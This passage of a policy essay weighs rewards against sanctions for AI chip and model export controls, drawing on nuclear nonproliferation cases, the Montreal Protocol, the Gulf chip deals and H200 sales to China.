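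Deterring the transfer of a model takes a much larger penalty than deterring the transfer of chips. In the earlier calculation, a recipient stood to lose 40 units if the supplier caught it, which was enough to deter a gain of 10 at a 30 per cent chance of detection. If the chance of tracing a leaked model is only 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 4. The supplier would then have to threaten a loss of more than 100, and few recipients depend on a supplier enough to lose that much.

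The supplier can also reduce what anyone would gain by cheating. Lohn estimates that Chinese models, many of which are open, are about half a year behind the leading American ones. A supplier has little to lose from a leak if it keeps its newest model on its own servers and hands over weights only when open models are about as good, although the recipient will value those weights less.

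## Do rewards or sanctions have the better record?

Penalties and rewards work only if the recipient expects them to be delivered. Governments have tried both for decades, mostly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and once to protect the ozone layer. Sanctions have worked best as threats against countries that depended on the United States and had not yet started a weapons programme. Rewards have worked best when the giver delivered them on time and could withhold them from anyone who broke or refused the deal. The most successful agreement, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, combined the two.

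### Civil nuclear help in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offers countries civil nuclear help in return for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

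It is hard to tell how much of this restraint was due to the civil help, because many members had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them or never wanted the bomb. Some of the help also backfired. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The exporting countries then tightened their conditions. From 1978 the United States sold nuclear goods only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992 (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). In 2008 the group exempted India, which still had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries could conclude that a country with a large enough market can get the reward of nuclear trade without joining the treaty.

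The United Arab Emirates made a clearer exchange in 2009, when it agreed not to make nuclear fuel and the United States agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy. Making fuel can bring a country close to a bomb. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, mentions a later agreement with Taiwan on the same terms. The Emirates has since opened four large reactors, and there is no public evidence that it has broken its promise. But it had no fuel plants to close, so it gave up little by agreeing.

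### Did civil help spread the bomb?

If civil nuclear help makes weapons programmes more likely, the treaty's reward undermines its purpose. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether it does, using more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

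Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave them technical aid related to the fuel cycle, which covers making and reprocessing nuclear fuel.

Miller's study of nuclear energy suggests the opposite. He looked at power reactors instead of agreements, recording whether each country had a reactor and whether it started a weapons programme in each year from 1954 to 2000. The table gives his results, with the number of new programmes calculated from his percentages.

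| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme. If reactors under construction count too, the risk more than doubles, but this result depends on four cases, including Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. Richer and more industrialised countries are more likely to have reactors, whether or not they want a bomb. After Miller adjusted for this, the odds of starting a programme were 40 per cent higher in countries with a reactor built or under way, a difference that could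 easily be due to chance. He found no clear effect in either direction in any of his nine statistical models.

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Governments that secretly want a bomb also have a reason to seek such agreements, so the wish for weapons may explain part of the link between civil nuclear help and weapons programmes. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that civil cooperation can even slow a developing country's progress towards a bomb. Statistical methods can't settle the matter because only 15 new weapons programmes began in almost half a century. The safest conclusion is that helping a country with sensitive technology, such as fuel-making, is riskier than supplying a reactor that runs on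 imported fuel.

Miller suggests two reasons why nuclear energy might not lead to the spread of weapons, and both matter for chips. A nuclear energy programme attracts inspectors and spies, who may notice a weapons programme. It also tends to make a country depend on others for fuel, since 31 countries have working nuclear power programmes but only 12 make fuel for the most common type of reactor. A government that builds a bomb therefore risks losing its electricity supply.

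### Why raw success rates mislead

Sanctions appear to have a poor record. Once a weapons programme was under way, American sanctions stopped it in only three of 22 cases, or 14 per cent. The figure comes from Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, which *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) reviews.

The low success rate may be a sign that the threat of sanctions works. Suppose 40 countries would start a weapons programme if nobody threatened them. A credible threat persuades 30 to give up the idea, and the ten most determined go ahead. Sanctions then stop one of the ten. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy prevented or stopped 31 of the 40 programmes. This is a selection problem, because the countries under sanctions are the ones least likely to give in.

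Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for this pattern in data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions much more credible by passing laws that required them. After that, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection rarely started nuclear weapons programmes. Most of the governments that still did so were isolated and had little to lose.

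South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before those laws, and the reviewers explain that neither expected sanctions. Both depended on American protection and backed down under American pressure. Sanctions can therefore stop a running programme if they come as a surprise or hurt more than the government expected.

This evidence is indirect because nobody can observe a programme that a threat prevented. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was also formed in the 1970s, when many countries were joining the NPT. Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, notes that some of the apparent effect of sanctions may be due to the treaty, although Miller's results hold when he accounts for NPT membership.

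Success rates can overstate or understate how well rewards work. If a supplier rewards only friendly countries, nearly all of them will comply, but most would have done so anyway. If a supplier offers rewards only after coercion has failed, as Drezner expects with adversaries, it will be dealing with the hardest cases, and rewards will look less effective than they are.

Miller's book concludes that rewards work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, doubts this, because a reward for restraint should work under the same conditions as a penalty for lack of restraint. He argues that American offers failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped their nuclear programmes. Pakistan had reason to expect this, because Washington needed its help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and made stopping Pakistan's nuclear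 programme a lower priority.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and reprocessing plant it used to produce plutonium, and to stop building two larger reactors. The United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal relations. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to check the freeze.

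The freeze lasted eight years. Congress disliked the deal, so the reward came more slowly. Fuel oil often arrived late, and construction of the first power reactor did not start in earnest until 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly begun work on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The United States confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the deal collapsed within months. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested its first nuclear weapon.

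Critics say North Korea took the oil and cheated. Defenders point out that it never completed two reactors that could have produced far more plutonium. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the pair could have made about 275 kilograms a year, enough for 34 bombs at eight kilograms each. Both sides have a point, but the freeze was worth far more than the oil given in exchange. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) likewise concludes that policy towards North Korea had some limited success when it included economic and political incentives. Decades of sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

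The deal had two faults that an AI agreement could repeat. Inspectors could see the frozen plants but not the enrichment work elsewhere, just as inspectors in Johor would not see a third data centre. The most valuable part of the reward also came last, so for eight years North Korea had little more than fuel oil to lose.

### The Iran deal

Sanctions and rewards worked in sequence in Iran. Broad international sanctions cut its oil income and helped bring it to serious negotiations. Under the 2015 deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by about two-thirds. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and accepted unusually close inspections. These limits lengthened the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, other governments lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

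The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. President Trump objected that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

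Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The UN sanctions returned in September through the procedure that prevented a veto. By the time this penalty came, Iran had been under American sanctions for seven years, so it had much less to lose than in 2015. The procedure did not restore the old limits or the inspectors' access, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel began new strikes.

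Opponents of the Iran nuclear deal say it only delayed an Iranian bomb and paid Iran in the meantime. Supporters reply that Iran kept to the limits for as long as it received something in return, and the timing supports them. The deal included a procedure for restoring sanctions if Iran cheated, but it gave Iran no protection if the United States withdrew.

Iran's reward was also smaller than it looked, because other American sanctions remained and many foreign banks and companies stayed away. Miller (2019) recommends making relief "prompt and meaningful", for example with government export credits and clear rules on what business is legal. He also advises governments to prioritise nuclear weapons over other disputes, so that a country that makes concessions on its nuclear programme can get relief without first settling every other dispute.

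### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries made the first cuts, while poorer countries had ten more years. From 1991, a fund paid their extra cost of switching to substitutes. Members had to stop trading in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which would have cut a non-member off from most of its suppliers and customers.

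The fund was partly meant to persuade China and India to join the treaty. Donors promised $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and members have phased out almost 99 per cent of the chemicals that the original controls cover.

Members report their production and trade every year, and a committee reviews any shortfall. The committee usually offers help first, but it can also recommend a caution or the loss of treaty privileges. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time, the members restricted its exports of the chemicals and supported foreign funding to help it stop. Russia ended its CFC production five years later.

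Scientists can also check compliance with the treaty by measuring the air, though no comparable measurement would reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown.

People disagree about which part of the treaty made it work. Because nearly every country joined, the trade ban rarely hurt anyone, and a count of imposed penalties would miss its effect. The fund clearly mattered to China and India, which held back until the members agreed to it. The problem was also easier than most, because chemical companies were developing affordable substitutes and no country needed CFCs to defend itself. Even so, it took both the fund and the trade ban to make joining affordable and staying out costly.

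### What chips have bought in the Gulf

When Washington announced its Gulf chip deals, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed a way to judge them in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. They argued that buyers of large numbers of chips should cut their financial ties to China, remove equipment from blacklisted Chinese companies such as Huawei, and report regularly on where the chips are. They also wanted the Gulf governments to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. They warned against accepting promises of investment in return, because these often include projects already under way.

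Offering access has secured some real concessions. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company said it had sold its stakes in Chinese firms, and it agreed to remove Huawei equipment. G42 made these concessions while it still needed American approval for most of the chips it wanted.

The reasons for later concessions are harder to identify. In July 2026 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42, to buy AI chips without individual licences. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the official notice cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, including help during the war that began in February. The notice also mentioned trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's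 *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the change as a reward for military help.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear what the United States received in return (*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*). Core42 says the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security, as Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. That may be true, but Core42 benefits from the change, and outsiders cannot check the claim without published inspection results.

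The same rule promised favourable treatment for chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the rule. This does not prove that the investment influenced the rule, but other governments may conclude that good relations with the president matter more than their record on chips.

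The Gulf deals therefore show that offering chips can secure cooperation, but provide little evidence that it leads buyers to comply with security rules. Washington also gave up some leverage. It could previously punish a buyer by not approving the next batch of chips, but now it would have to revoke an ally's licence-free status. Losing that status would still hurt the Gulf states because they have staked their AI plans on Nvidia, as Hancock (2026) describes in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*.

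### Did the H200 change China's plans?

Supporters of the decision to sell H200 chips to China hoped that Chinese companies would keep using American technology and buy fewer Chinese chips. According to Technopolis News, Jensen Huang argued in April 2026 that to "concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States.

So far, the sales have not visibly slowed China's effort to make its own chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. By August, Chinese chips led the domestic market, according to James. In November, Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

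Some evidence supports the other side. Several big Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, so they clearly wanted the chips. If Beijing had let them buy freely, Huawei would probably have sold fewer of its own chips. Large-scale deliveries also lasted only a few months, which is too short to change an industrial policy that China has pursued for more than a decade.

Denial did not stop that policy either. China's effort predates the American export controls of 2022, which gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy at home. Denial can, however, limit how many good chips China has while it catches up. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the new export policy would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. They expect China to rely on the imports only temporarily,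 while domestic production grows.

The H200 sales are a poor test of rewards, because Washington did not ask China to limit its chip industry or admit inspectors in return. Like Pakistan in Coe's account, China could get the benefit without giving up what worried the supplier.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

As with nuclear technology, a handful of suppliers control the best AI chips, and recipients want them for peaceful purposes. Chips may give suppliers even more leverage, because a chip is worn out or outdated within about five years, whereas a reactor needs new fuel but can run for 60.

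The comparison with nuclear power is weaker for AI chips because the same chips provide both the benefit and the danger. A supplier can sell a power reactor and its fuel while withholding the equipment for making bomb material, as the United States did with the Emirates. The closest equivalent for AI is renting out computing power, which the supplier can monitor and cut off.

Competition between AI suppliers is also fiercer. Miller cites studies that found that rivalry between nuclear suppliers led them to lower their export standards. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and Chinese chips, though further behind, are improving. If the United States asks for inspections and China does not, some recipients will accept a worse product with fewer conditions. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because nearly all producers joined.

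The United States also competes in the industry it would regulate. Rich countries cut their own CFCs before they asked poorer countries to cut theirs. Under most proposals for AI access, by contrast, the supplier would keep training larger models while the recipient promised not to. A small country with no plans to build a leading model may not mind, but China would see the condition as a way of keeping it behind.

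The earlier agreements still suggest when each instrument is likely to work. Sanctions work best when the supplier announces them before the violation and applies them to friends as well as enemies. They also work best on countries that depend on the supplier and have not yet invested heavily in the forbidden activity, as is true of most importers of AI chips. For a reward to work, the supplier has to name the conduct it wants, deliver the benefit in stages from the start, and refuse it to countries that do not comply. Washington met few of these conditions with the H200 or the Emirati rule of July 2026.

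Rewards and sanctions also overlap, since a supplier can punish a country by withdrawing what it provides. South Korea and Taiwan gave in because they stood to lose trade and protection that the United States was already providing. To enforce its conditions this way, a supplier must be providing something of value and be willing to stop. The best-supported approach to a country without its own chip industry is therefore to give it regular access and state in advance what would end that access.

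China meets few of the conditions for either rewards or sanctions to work. It does not depend on American chips enough to fear losing them, and its government limits how many its companies may buy. A bargain with China would probably have to include something other than chips, such as matching limits on American training runs.
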